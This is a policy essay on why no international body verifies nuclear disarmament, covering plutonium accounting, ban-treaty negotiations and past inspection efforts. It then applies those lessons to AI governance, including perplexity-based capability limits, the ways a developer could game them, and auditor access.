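Whether the total can be measured accurately enough depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose the plutonium comes out in 2,500 containers of 4 kilograms each, and each measurement is off by about 1 per cent, or 40 grams. If the errors are random, some readings will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. The error in the total then grows only with the square root of the number of containers, giving 40 grams × √2,500 = 2 kilograms, which is within the limit. But if the instrument is badly calibrated and reads 1 per cent high every time,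 the errors add up to 100 kilograms. Inspectors would therefore have to keep testing their instruments against samples of known mass, and preferably use more than one kind of instrument.

A bigger difficulty is that the declared figure in the comparison comes from the state's own records, some of which go back to the 1940s. When the US Department of Energy added up the country's plutonium in 1996, it found 2.8 tonnes less in its stores than in its records, out of about 111 tonnes made or acquired. The department attributed the gap to causes such as poor early measurements, material stuck in pipes and plutonium thrown out with waste. Nobody has shown that any of the missing plutonium was stolen. But 2.8 tonnes is enough for 350 bombs, and an inspector who found such a gap in a less trusted country would have no easy way to rule out a hidden stockpile.

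A closed balance also cannot reveal material the state never declared. If a government had 10.1 tonnes, declared 10 and hid the rest in a tunnel, inspectors could account for all 10 declared tonnes and the books would balance. To catch this, inspectors would have to reconstruct the programme's history, as they did in South Africa, and search for hidden material.

How well the fissile-material method works depends heavily on the size of the programme. A 1 per cent error in the accounts of a country with 50 kilograms of plutonium is half a kilogram, which is too little to make a bomb. The method could come close to ruling out hidden bombs in the smallest arsenals and still miss enough material for dozens in the largest.

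### Checking that nothing is there

Much of the method's reliability depends on the open sector, where inspectors must confirm that no nuclear weapons are present. In March 2023 UNIDIR tested this at a former air-defence missile base in Menzingen, Switzerland, with the Swiss armed forces, researchers from Princeton and other partners. The team practised inspecting a storage site and used radiation detectors to confirm that containers there did not hold a nuclear weapon.

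Confirming that nuclear material is absent raises fewer secrecy problems than confirming that a warhead is real. If a container holds no plutonium or uranium, its radiation readings reveal nothing about weapons design, and the host has no reason to hide them. If the readings indicate either material, the inspectors have found a violation, or at least something the host has to explain.

The Menzingen test showed that the procedures can be carried out at a working scale, but the site was small and its owner wanted the inspectors to succeed. A large arsenal would have bunkers, laboratories and factories spread across a continent. Because shielding can hide highly enriched uranium, inspectors would also have to open some containers or probe them with their own radiation source.

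The same procedures would suit Article 4's rule on hosting another country's nuclear weapons, which no one is assigned to verify. If Belgium or Turkey had the American bombs removed, it could invite inspectors to confirm that the vaults were empty, and they would not need to see a bomb.

### Partners or suspects

The working group's co-chairs expect the process to be cooperative. New Zealand's representative told the 2025 meeting that most thinking about verification comes from the Cold War, when two hostile powers each assumed the other would cheat and demanded very high confidence that it had not. On this view, a nuclear-armed state that joins the ban treaty has decided that its weapons are worthless or even harmful. It will look for ways to prove that it has changed, and the inspectors' job is to help it do so.

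Brazil and Mexico call this "cooperative transparency" and contrast it with the "managed compliance" of treaties between countries that keep their weapons. New Zealand has paid for research to develop the idea. Moritz Kütt at the University of Hamburg has worked on which elements of a weapons programme a state would have to eliminate. Nick Ritchie at the University of York has led a series of reports on verification methods, irreversibility, options for the authority, and what a legal duty to "cooperate" with it would require.

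New Zealand's delegation drew two conclusions from the York work. The first was that specialists generally agree with IPNDV that multilateral verification is possible. The second was that disarmament can become irreversible "in a practical sense", meaning that a state makes going back as slow, costly and difficult as possible. Because no state can unlearn how to build a bomb, Article 4's requirement of "irreversible elimination" needs some definition of this kind to mean anything.

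The York case studies include France's closure of the plants that made its fissile material and the end of the Royal Air Force's nuclear role. The second proved much easier to reverse. France dismantled its plants after 1996, and rebuilding them would take years and billions of euros. The Royal Air Force gave up its last nuclear bombs in 1998 but still had bases, pilots and bombers. In June 2025, three months after New Zealand's presentation, the British government announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs.

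The cooperative view fits South Africa but is less convincing as a general assumption. A government can be sincere while some of its officers or scientists are not, and a later government may regret the decision. A country might also join under pressure, perhaps to end sanctions. A disarming country's neighbours would have the most at stake. If Pakistan disarmed, India would want proof that did not depend on Pakistan's honesty, and a process that began by assuming good faith might not provide it.

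The co-chairs still propose to verify a disarming state's claims, and the New Zealand representative said that the inspections would probably be "highly intrusive". The change would mainly be in how inspectors interpret ambiguous evidence. A gap of 50 kilograms in old plutonium records, which might be grounds for accusation under an arms control treaty between rivals, would under the ban treaty lead to a joint search of the archives. That seems a reasonable way to treat a cooperative state, provided that the parties have agreed beforehand what to do if the search finds nothing.

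### Is a ban without a verifier empty?

The Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the treaty in 2017, gave inadequate verification as one of its reasons. Critics in other NATO countries object more sharply that the treaty requires nuclear-armed states to disarm under the supervision of a body that does not exist, using methods that nobody has agreed. They argue that a government that depended on nuclear weapons for its security could hardly give them up, or advise an ally to, without knowing who would check that its rivals had done the same. In their view, a ban with no means of verifying disarmament is little more than a statement of disapproval.

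Supporters reply that verification has to suit the state that is disarming. New Zealand's representative said that the text leaves room for arrangements "tailored to a specific context", and that the level of assurance will depend on how complex the programme is and how willing the state is to engage. The plutonium balance supports this, because any single set of rules would be either too loose for a country with 50 kilograms or impossible to meet for one with 100 tonnes.

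The reply justifies leaving the plan open, but not leaving the authority unnamed. The Chemical Weapons Convention created its inspectorate in 1997 with general rules that applied to all parties, and the inspectors then worked out detailed arrangements for each destruction plant. The ban treaty's parties could similarly choose a body now and leave it to negotiate each plan later, which Article 4 already requires the authority to do.

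A better defence of the delay is that 75 states without nuclear weapons might choose an authority that no nuclear-armed state would ever let in, and the parties would then have to replace it or bargain over it. By contrast, the United States and Russia, which owned nearly all the world's declared chemical weapons, helped write the chemical convention and accepted its inspectorate when they ratified it. Leaving the choice open gives the first state to disarm some say in who inspects it. That could make joining more attractive, but it is also a weakness, because the state would be influencing its own inspection.

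The lack of an authority matters little in practice today, because no state that would need one is close to joining, but it would quickly matter much more if that changed. Once a nuclear-armed state ratified, the treaty would take effect for it after 90 days, and its plan would be due within another 60. Five months is very little time to choose an agency, agree its mandate, find people familiar with warhead plants and prepare to negotiate with a government that knows far more about its programme than the parties do. Years of public debate would probably precede such a ratification, and the parties could use them to prepare, but South Africa kept its decision to disarm secret until the work was done.

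### What the parties had decided by December 2026

The March 2025 meeting did not choose an authority. The United Nations draft report lists 55 participating parties. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* describes decisions on a trust fund for victims, the Scientific Advisory Group and the programme of work between meetings, but none designating an authority. The working group's co-chairs called developing verification arrangements a "multi-year mission" and listed six further lines of inquiry. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Malaysia and the Philippines were to lead the work on an authority from then until the review conference.

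Eighteen months later the parties were still discussing which body and which techniques to use, as Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner for the treaty, wrote on 15 September 2026 in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*.

The first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and the South African diplomat Xolisa Mabhongo presided. AP's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Besides the parties, 26 states that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, and 46 others came as observers. The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

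The declaration is mostly about the dangers of nuclear weapons. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes its attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and its call for all other states to join the treaty. The decisions that drew most attention concern people harmed by nuclear explosions. The parties agreed on a programme to match affected communities with offers of help, but put off creating the trust fund. A special committee will work out the fund's legal, administrative and financial arrangements, according to Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper.

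It is less clear whether any of the nine decisions designates an authority under Article 4. Kawasaki wrote on 6 December that the conference had made progress on verifying disarmament, among other subjects. That could mean anything from adopting a new programme of work to choosing the CTBTO for testing, as Austria had wanted. AP, Jiji Press and Akahata do not mention a designation in their reports of the outcome. Reporters would probably have noticed a decision to appoint the world's first nuclear disarmament inspectorate, because it would have been the conference's most important institutional step. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the parties had designated anyone, but only the text of the decisions can settle the matter.

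The parties will next meet from 27 November to 1 December 2028, with Indonesia presiding. If a nuclear-armed state joined before then and the parties had still not designated a competent international authority, the Secretary-General would have to convene them early.

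## Explanations for the missing agency, compared

The ban treaty obliges its parties to appoint an inspectorate but has no nuclear-armed party to inspect. The Trilateral Initiative included two nuclear-armed states and the IAEA and had a prototype instrument, but neither state ever had to submit any plutonium. Because these attempts failed in different ways, they are useful for testing the explanations for why no agency exists.

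Five explanations are worth testing. There may be nothing yet for an agency to verify. The need to protect warhead secrets may rule out foreign inspectors. Nuclear-armed states may prefer arrangements that they control and can end. American and Russian inspections may have met the need for verification. The IAEA's unused powers may have made a new body seem unnecessary. The preference for control fits the cases best. Ritchie (2022) defends a version of this explanation in *Constructing verification*, a chapter in a UN study of the ban treaty, arguing that powerful states set the terms of verification in ways that delay disarmament.

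### Nothing to verify yet

The Russian Federation's *Российский вклад в доклад Генсекретаря ООН 80-й сессии ГА ООН*, a 2025 reply to the UN Secretary-General, makes the clearest case for waiting. Russia argues that inspection methods depend on what a treaty limits, so work on practical tools is premature while nobody knows the terms of the next one. On this view, the agency is missing because states have not yet agreed which weapons to eliminate, and they will name an inspector once they have.

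The INF Treaty fits well with the explanation that a treaty gets inspectors when it sets a definite task. It required the destruction of a class of missiles and provided for inspectors. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no inspectors, sets no definite task.

But some disarmament steps had no international inspector even after governments had agreed on them. In the 1990s Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory back to Russia, and no international body tracked them until they were dismantled. The plutonium agreement of 2000 is harder to reconcile with Russia's argument, because it gave inspectors a definite task. Four years after it entered into force, neither Russia nor the United States had concluded verification arrangements with the IAEA.

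The explanation also leaves open why states have agreed on so few steps. Sagan's *Good Faith and Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* recounts that some non-aligned states wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to take effect only after ratification of a comprehensive test ban. Washington and Moscow resisted this link. Their objection had merit, since no such ban is in force even now. Still, both governments helped keep specific disarmament steps out of the treaty, and both are among those that now see nothing for an agency to verify.

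### Secret warheads

Russia argues that secrecy about nuclear weapons makes it hard to involve non-nuclear countries in verification. Experts need to know how weapons are built, stored, moved and maintained to design useful inspections, but Russia says it cannot share these details with people from non-nuclear countries, who might then help a weapons programme. Without the details, it argues, they could only imitate verification.

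If secrecy were the main obstacle, the United States and Russia should have gone furthest in inspecting each other's warheads, because they have the least to teach each other about building them. Yet their inspectors only counted covered cones and never followed a warhead to dismantlement. This evidence is not conclusive, because each side still has design details to hide from the other. A better test is material that is no longer secret, such as plutonium its owner has melted down. International inspectors could monitor all of it without learning anything about warheads, but the nuclear-weapon states choose what to submit and may take it back.

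Inspectors could also track warheads without learning their secrets. Mayhew and colleagues describe the Warhead Passport, a tracking system developed at the James Martin Center. The owner declares where each warhead is, and seals and sensors show whether it leaves the declared sites. The system mathematically scrambles the data about each warhead so that inspectors can check its identity and status without reading the details. Nobody measures the warhead, so the system cannot prove that it is real. But the other side already knows much about where warheads are, and faking a whole arsenal's movements to match that knowledge would take enormous effort. An agency could do this work without first solving the problem of how to authenticate warheads.

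What counts as secret can also change. Ritchie points out that nuclear-armed states decide for themselves which information is too sensitive to share. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) notes that in 2010 the United States declassified the size of its stockpile, 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, and its history back to 1962. A warhead total is far less sensitive than a warhead design, but it is among the first things an inspectorate would need.

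Russia's complaint about imitation is partly justified, since neither the British-Norwegian exercises nor IPNDV's used a real warhead. Secrecy explains why inspecting warheads is slow and difficult and why an agency would have to begin with simpler tasks, but not why no agency has been given those tasks.

### Arrangements the owners can end

If nuclear-armed states mainly want control, they should accept inspections they can stop and avoid those they cannot. Most of the cases fit this prediction. The nuclear-weapon states can withdraw facilities from their voluntary safeguards, and Russia suspended New START and later left the plutonium agreement. The Trilateral Initiative would have barred a state from taking back material once it had submitted it, and neither the United States nor Russia signed. IPNDV, which the United States helped found, binds nobody. The UN Security Council, where the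 five nuclear-weapon states have vetoes, did impose intrusive inspections on Iraq.

Political promises are even easier to drop. According to Sagan, American officials at the 2005 review conference would not discuss the thirteen disarmament steps that the United States had accepted five years earlier. Sagan agrees that the steps were not legally binding but calls the refusal an "evasion of the spirit of the bargain".

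Ritchie describes how demands for verification can themselves prevent disarmament. Nuclear-armed states value their weapons highly, so they regard a rival's hidden warheads as an unacceptable danger and demand nearly perfect verification. Nobody can provide that, so disarmament looks impossible. If nuclear weapons are going to exist forever, they seem all the more worth having. Governments can therefore keep raising the standard while saying they are working towards disarmament. Egypt's delegate voiced a similar suspicion in November 2025, warning a UN committee that talks on verification could become "an additional pretext to delay", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

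In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to limit each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, in a treaty with no inspections of its own. This partly supports Ritchie, because it suggests that governments don't insist on strict verification when they want cuts. But START I inspections were still running, and a few hidden warheads matter much less between arsenals of that size than they would near zero. A government can therefore sincerely demand strict verification for complete disarmament even if it accepted less for a reduction to about 2,000 warheads.

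The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence against explaining the missing agency by a preference for control, because the United States and Russia accepted permanent international inspectors for a whole class of weapon. Ritchie answers that these two countries largely shaped the convention's verification rules and those of the test ban. That suggests they can tolerate an agency they help to design. But they could help to design a nuclear one too, so something else must be stopping them. The main difference is probably that both had decided they could do without chemical weapons, and neither has decided that about nuclear weapons.

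### Good enough for Washington and Moscow

Mayhew and colleagues report that diplomats and military experts at a recent workshop in Vienna recognised that bilateral inspections between nuclear-armed states are easier to manage than multilateral ones. If bilateral inspections had removed the demand for an international agency, other countries should have been content without one while the inspections lasted, and interest in an agency should have grown once they stopped.

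Bilateral inspection did not satisfy other countries. In 2017, while New START inspections were running normally, 122 of them adopted a treaty that calls for an international authority to verify disarmament. At the Vienna workshop, participants from non-nuclear-weapon states objected that bilateral inspection requires them to trust that the nuclear-weapon states are complying. Their countries had forgone nuclear weapons partly because of what the nuclear-weapon states had promised.

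The United States and Russia also did not turn to an international body after their inspections stopped in 2020. In late 2025 the United States voted in a UN committee against a temporary UN group of verification experts. Its delegate explained the vote to the committee on 3 November, citing "extensive costs". The delegate also said that a shortage of conferences or working groups was not holding up disarmament, and blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in arms control. Russia had called the plan for the group a mistake a few months earlier. New START's limits expired only in February 2026, so interest in an international body may still grow, but there is little sign of it so far.

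Bilateral inspection helps explain why Washington and Moscow saw little use for an agency. Mayhew and colleagues, two of whom worked on arms control for the American and Russian governments, write that the treaties were mainly meant to preserve a military balance and prevent a surprise attack. Warheads in storage could not be used in such an attack, so negotiators left them out of the treaties. Hartwell and Spilman add that the two sides began formally exchanging information only in the early 1970s, when their arsenals were nearly equal. The two governments did not need a third party to confirm the balance, and they were not trying to eliminate their arsenals.

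The non-nuclear states kept asking, but they had less to bargain with after 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Hartwell and Spilman describe the exchange as "permanence with accountability", in which the non-nuclear states gave up some of their leverage for better ways to hold the nuclear-weapon states to account. They got a stronger review process, but its last three conferences have ended without agreement.

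### The IAEA in reserve

Egypt voted for the UN expert group but doubted it was needed. Its delegate told the UN committee that existing experience and the IAEA's role could already meet the need. Governments have tended to turn to the IAEA for verification tasks, as they did for South Africa, the Trilateral Initiative and the plutonium agreement.

The IAEA's existence has not stopped governments from planning other bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an International Disarmament Organization in 1961, when the IAEA was four years old. It would also have inspected tanks and troops, which the IAEA could not do. In 1996 states created a separate organisation for the test ban. The negotiators of the nuclear weapons ban treaty removed part of the role their first draft had given the IAEA.

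The IAEA also cannot use its power until somebody asks it to act. Mayhew and colleagues contrast it with the chemical weapons and test-ban organisations, which deal with all aspects of their treaties. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty handle many questions about it themselves at review conferences. The IAEA therefore cannot put disarmament verification on its own agenda as a dedicated agency could. Its reserve powers may explain why some diplomats feel no urgency about a new body, but not why nuclear-armed states leave those powers unused. This is probably the weakest of the five explanations for the missing agency.

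### Agreement first or agency first

The explanations lead to a practical dispute about whether an agency has to wait for a disarmament agreement. The case for agreement first, as the Russian Federation makes it, goes roughly like this:

1. Different agreements need different inspections.
2. Nobody knows what the next agreement will limit.
3. Inspection terms are part of the overall bargain, so settling them separately beforehand weakens the negotiations.
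4. Therefore the agreement has to come first.

The case for agency first combines arguments from several people who want more preparation, although most of them stop short of asking for a full agency:

1. States will not give up their last nuclear weapons unless they can be confident that their rivals are doing the same.
2. That confidence requires trained inspectors and tested methods.
3. Building these takes longer than political opportunities usually last.
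4. Therefore at least the core of an agency has to come first.

Russia's first premise is true but exaggerated, because many verification methods carry over from one agreement to the next. New START, for example, reused much of what the United States and Russia had learned under START I. The third premise applies to the final terms, such as how many inspections each side may carry out. It is less convincing for research, because a negotiator can still refuse to use an instrument that scientists have tested.

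The first premise does not hold for every country. South Africa gave up its bombs without waiting for inspectors. But it had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and India or Pakistan would probably want much more assurance. The third premise has better support. The United States and Russia cooperated on the Trilateral Initiative for six years, but when political interest faded, its participants still had not worked out how inspectors could trust the equipment.

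Past treaties also don't show whether the agency or the agreement must come first. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was already running safeguards in the 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it its main job, according to Mayhew and colleagues. But its members negotiated the detailed rules for that job only after the treaty entered into force in 1970. The Chemical Weapons Convention created its inspectorate and defined the inspectorate's duties at the same time. For the test ban, governments agreed on the text first, then built most of the monitoring system before the treaty took effect. That system, designed to have 337 facilities, detected North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009, according to *Verification, compliance and enforcement*, a handbook chapter for members of parliament. The chapter also argues for agreement first, because the good relations needed to negotiate a disarmament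 treaty would remove many of the obstacles to verifying it.

The dispute is easier to think through if one separates an agency's expertise from its authority. Only an agreement can determine which warheads inspectors may see, when the owner must destroy them by and who rules on a suspected violation. An agency could have trained staff, instruments and secure archives before then. Preparing early would waste some money if no agreement followed, but governments that waited might lose the chance to carry out an agreement if one came.

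Governments argue for whichever order suits them, treaty first or agency first. Russia says that work on verification methods must wait for a treaty, while in NATO countries, critics of the ban treaty say that a treaty without a verifier is not credible. If states accepted both objections, neither the treaty nor the agency could come first.

### What each case lacked

No attempt failed for lack of money alone. South Africa comes closest to having everything listed in the table, but it dismantled its bombs before verification began. In the table, "method" means a way to verify the specific task attempted, which was often much narrower than disarmament.

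| Case | Legal duty | Method | Willing nuclear-armed party | Funding | Named body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 disarmament plan | No, principles only | Partial; none for warheads | Two, on paper | None | Yes, never created |
| Article VI | To negotiate only | None | None for inspection | None | None |
| US-Russian inspections | Yes, until 2026 | Yes, for missiles and deployed warheads | Two, until 2020 | The two governments | None; the parties inspected |
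| IAEA in South Africa | Safeguards only; weapons sites by invitation | Yes, after the fact | Yes, already disarmed | IAEA | IAEA |
| Trilateral Initiative | No, agreement unsigned | Prototype, for plutonium | Two, for a time | Not settled | IAEA |
| UK-Norway Initiative | None | Partial, in exercises | Britain, for research | Research only | None |
| IPNDV | None | Partial, in exercises | Three, for research | Voluntary | None |
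| Ban treaty | Yes, for its parties | Proposed, partly tested | None | Disarming state "should" pay | No known designation |

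## AI governance tasks with no body assigned to them

Governments and companies are dividing up the work of governing artificial intelligence (AI), and they may be leaving some tasks unassigned, as happened with verifying nuclear disarmament.

### A warning from the nuclear record

When several institutions divide a set of tasks, the task that would constrain the strongest parties may go to none of them, even if nobody planned it that way. This does not always happen. The United States and Russia, for example, accepted international inspectors for their chemical weapons.

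Ritchie's argument that powerful states set the terms of verification comes close to this warning, but it is about nuclear weapons. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), arguing that with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Baker recommended building an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps once governments wanted to.

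In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. The IAEA has strong powers over countries without nuclear weapons but weak ones over the five nuclear-weapon states, which are the closest counterparts to today's leading AI developers. An AI authority modeled on the IAEA could therefore have only weak powers over those developers.

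Applying the warning about divided tasks to AI is an inference from the nuclear cases. Whether it holds depends on who does what.

### Six tasks and their holders

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel | None |
| Standards | Companies, standards bodies, the EU | Binding only where a law adopts them |
| Incident reporting | National and EU authorities | A duty to report in some places |
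| Testing models | National institutes, the EU's AI Office, private evaluators | Mostly by consent; legal powers in the EU |
| Verifying agreed limits on training or capability | Nobody | – |
| Responding to a breach of such limits | Nobody internationally | National or EU law, where it applies |

Of the AI governance tasks, scientific assessment is the most clearly assigned. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and it first met on 3 March 2026. The panel released its first findings on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that there is currently no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also said that governments need evidence to act, but that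 it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

The panel studies AI and does not supervise anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* presents it as a possible source of shared evidence for governments, if it can balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The UN's other new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes its two-day session in Geneva in July, where governments, companies and researchers discussed how to regulate AI. By November the Dialogue's new co-chairs were preparing a second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

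Several governments have institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in November 2024 to develop shared testing methods. China was not a founding member. Like IPNDV, the network can improve methods but cannot use them on anyone who objects. It cannot require a company to submit a model, and its members have tested models largely by agreement with the developers.

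The EU's AI Office is closer to an inspectorate. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the Office, can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies must report serious incidents involving the most powerful models, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act's timetable set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

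Nothing comparable to these powers exists for warheads. But the Act sets no ceiling on how capable a model may become, so the Office has no limit to verify. The Office's authority comes from access to the European market, and it is much less clear how far that authority reaches when an American or Chinese company trains a model and uses it only internally. Companies often keep their newest models internal for months. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, disclosed three such models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

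Military AI is also largely outside this system. The General Assembly confined the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Nuclear safeguards have a similar exclusion. Few governments would have agreed to these arrangements without the exclusions, but the AI exclusions leave a government's own military AI programme with no international inspector.

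### Limits on capability

In 2026 companies began proposing commitments that an inspectorate could verify. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare their models by a measure called perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits and commit not to cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

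Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, from an enormous amount of writing. In reinforcement learning, the company then rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would set a minimum.

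Eight days later, Altman and Brockman set out the wider plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thought this amounted to no limits at all. That is too harsh, because a changing limit can still bind a company while it is in force, but only if somebody can tell when the company has crossed it.

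Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Three years earlier, they had called for an international authority with powers of inspection, an idea they have not necessarily abandoned. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for a mechanism to connect national and international standards, along with common measurements and incident reporting, but none of these amounts to an inspectorate with a mandate to verify a capability limit.

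Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's own pretraining figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. According to Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, these were that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, that companies can shift the score by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

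Kaplan's figures support the first point. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, had almost the same pretraining score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Independent work by Ivanov also supports it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models released for download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a perplexity cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

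### Measuring, looking and acting

In Pachocki's plan, according to Kaplan, each lab could use perplexity as a measure individually. But the labs calculate it with their own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 40-character sentence equally well, and each needs 24 bits of information to specify it. If one company divides the sentence into 8 tokens, its model needs 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2³, or 8. If the other divides it into 12, its model needs 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2², or 4. A tester could fix this by counting bits per character, which gives 0.6 for both, but somebody has to set that rule and choose the text.

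In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an independent third party could fairly easily make a single test for all the companies. They worry more about cheating. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

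A subtler version might escape notice. If the developer trained the model with a perplexity of 8 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, instead of the usual one in eight, the average would rise from 3 bits to about 3.17, and the reported perplexity from 8 to about 9. If the agreed floor were 8.5, the model would appear to be within the limit but would have lost little real capability.

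Larsen and colleagues say auditors would have to read the pretraining code and data to catch such tricks, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see whether it has hidden abilities. This requires far more access than reading a published score, including access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have an honest reason to change its training method.

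No one has yet settled who would act on a breach. Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the accord at least provides a forum for negotiating a limit. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It therefore has about as much force as the thirteen steps that the 2000 NPT review conference agreed on.

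A slow response would also be harmful. Under a cap, companies could go on discovering better training methods without using them, a build-up that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A company that left the agreement could then apply two years of unused discoveries at once and perhaps quickly reach the level it would have reached without the cap. This is similar to breakout in nuclear disarmament. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap because the benefit of the time gained could outweigh the harm from the later jump.

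One objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI developers are companies. No higher authority can search a nuclear-armed state's weapons plants, but a government can demand a company's documents, enter its buildings and shut it down. On this view, AI needs ordinary regulators more than an international inspectorate.

The objection is strong within a single country but weaker when the leading developers are in two rival countries, because an American regulator cannot inspect a Chinese data centre and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. Governments also have their own interest in the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A government in that position can restrain its companies but has a reason not to, so a rival government would probably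 not believe its claim to have done so.

### Access by permission

Outside experts already inspect AI companies in some depth. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

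Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Commercial self-interest surely played some part, but the concern about spreading dangerous knowledge is reasonable and resembles the one behind Article I of the NPT.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters. This is much better than silence, and similar to the IAEA's duty to report that a government has refused it access. But METR's right came from an arrangement with the company it was examining, rather than from a treaty like the IAEA's.

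Under the White House accord, outside auditors are to assess whether a company's own controls are working and report to an independent committee of the company's board. An auditor could conclude that every control worked as designed without asking whether the model was too capable to be safe. The accord does not provide for auditors to report to a government or another company, so a rival that wanted to know whether the company was keeping to a limit would still have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

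| | METR at Anthropic | White House accord | A perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | How far AI is speeding up AI research | Whether internal controls work | Whether a model is within the limit |
| Access needed | Internal evidence | Enough to test the controls | Training code, data and the model |
| Who receives the findings | METR and Anthropic; the public sees a redacted version | A committee of the board | Not settled |
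| Source of the right | Company agreement | Voluntary accord | None yet |

An information barrier might help. A box that calculates a model's perplexity and shows only whether the model is within the limit would protect the exact score. But it would have the same weakness as the equipment in the Norwegian exercise. Inspectors would still need to know that the model they were testing was the company's strongest, and a company could present an older model while keeping a better one elsewhere. Finding an undeclared model is harder than testing a declared one, and it requires looking at the hardware.

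### Chips, data centres and workloads

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computer chips, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of them and few companies can make them. Training can also be measured in arithmetic operations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 of these chips would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

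A verification system might combine several of the proposed methods like this:

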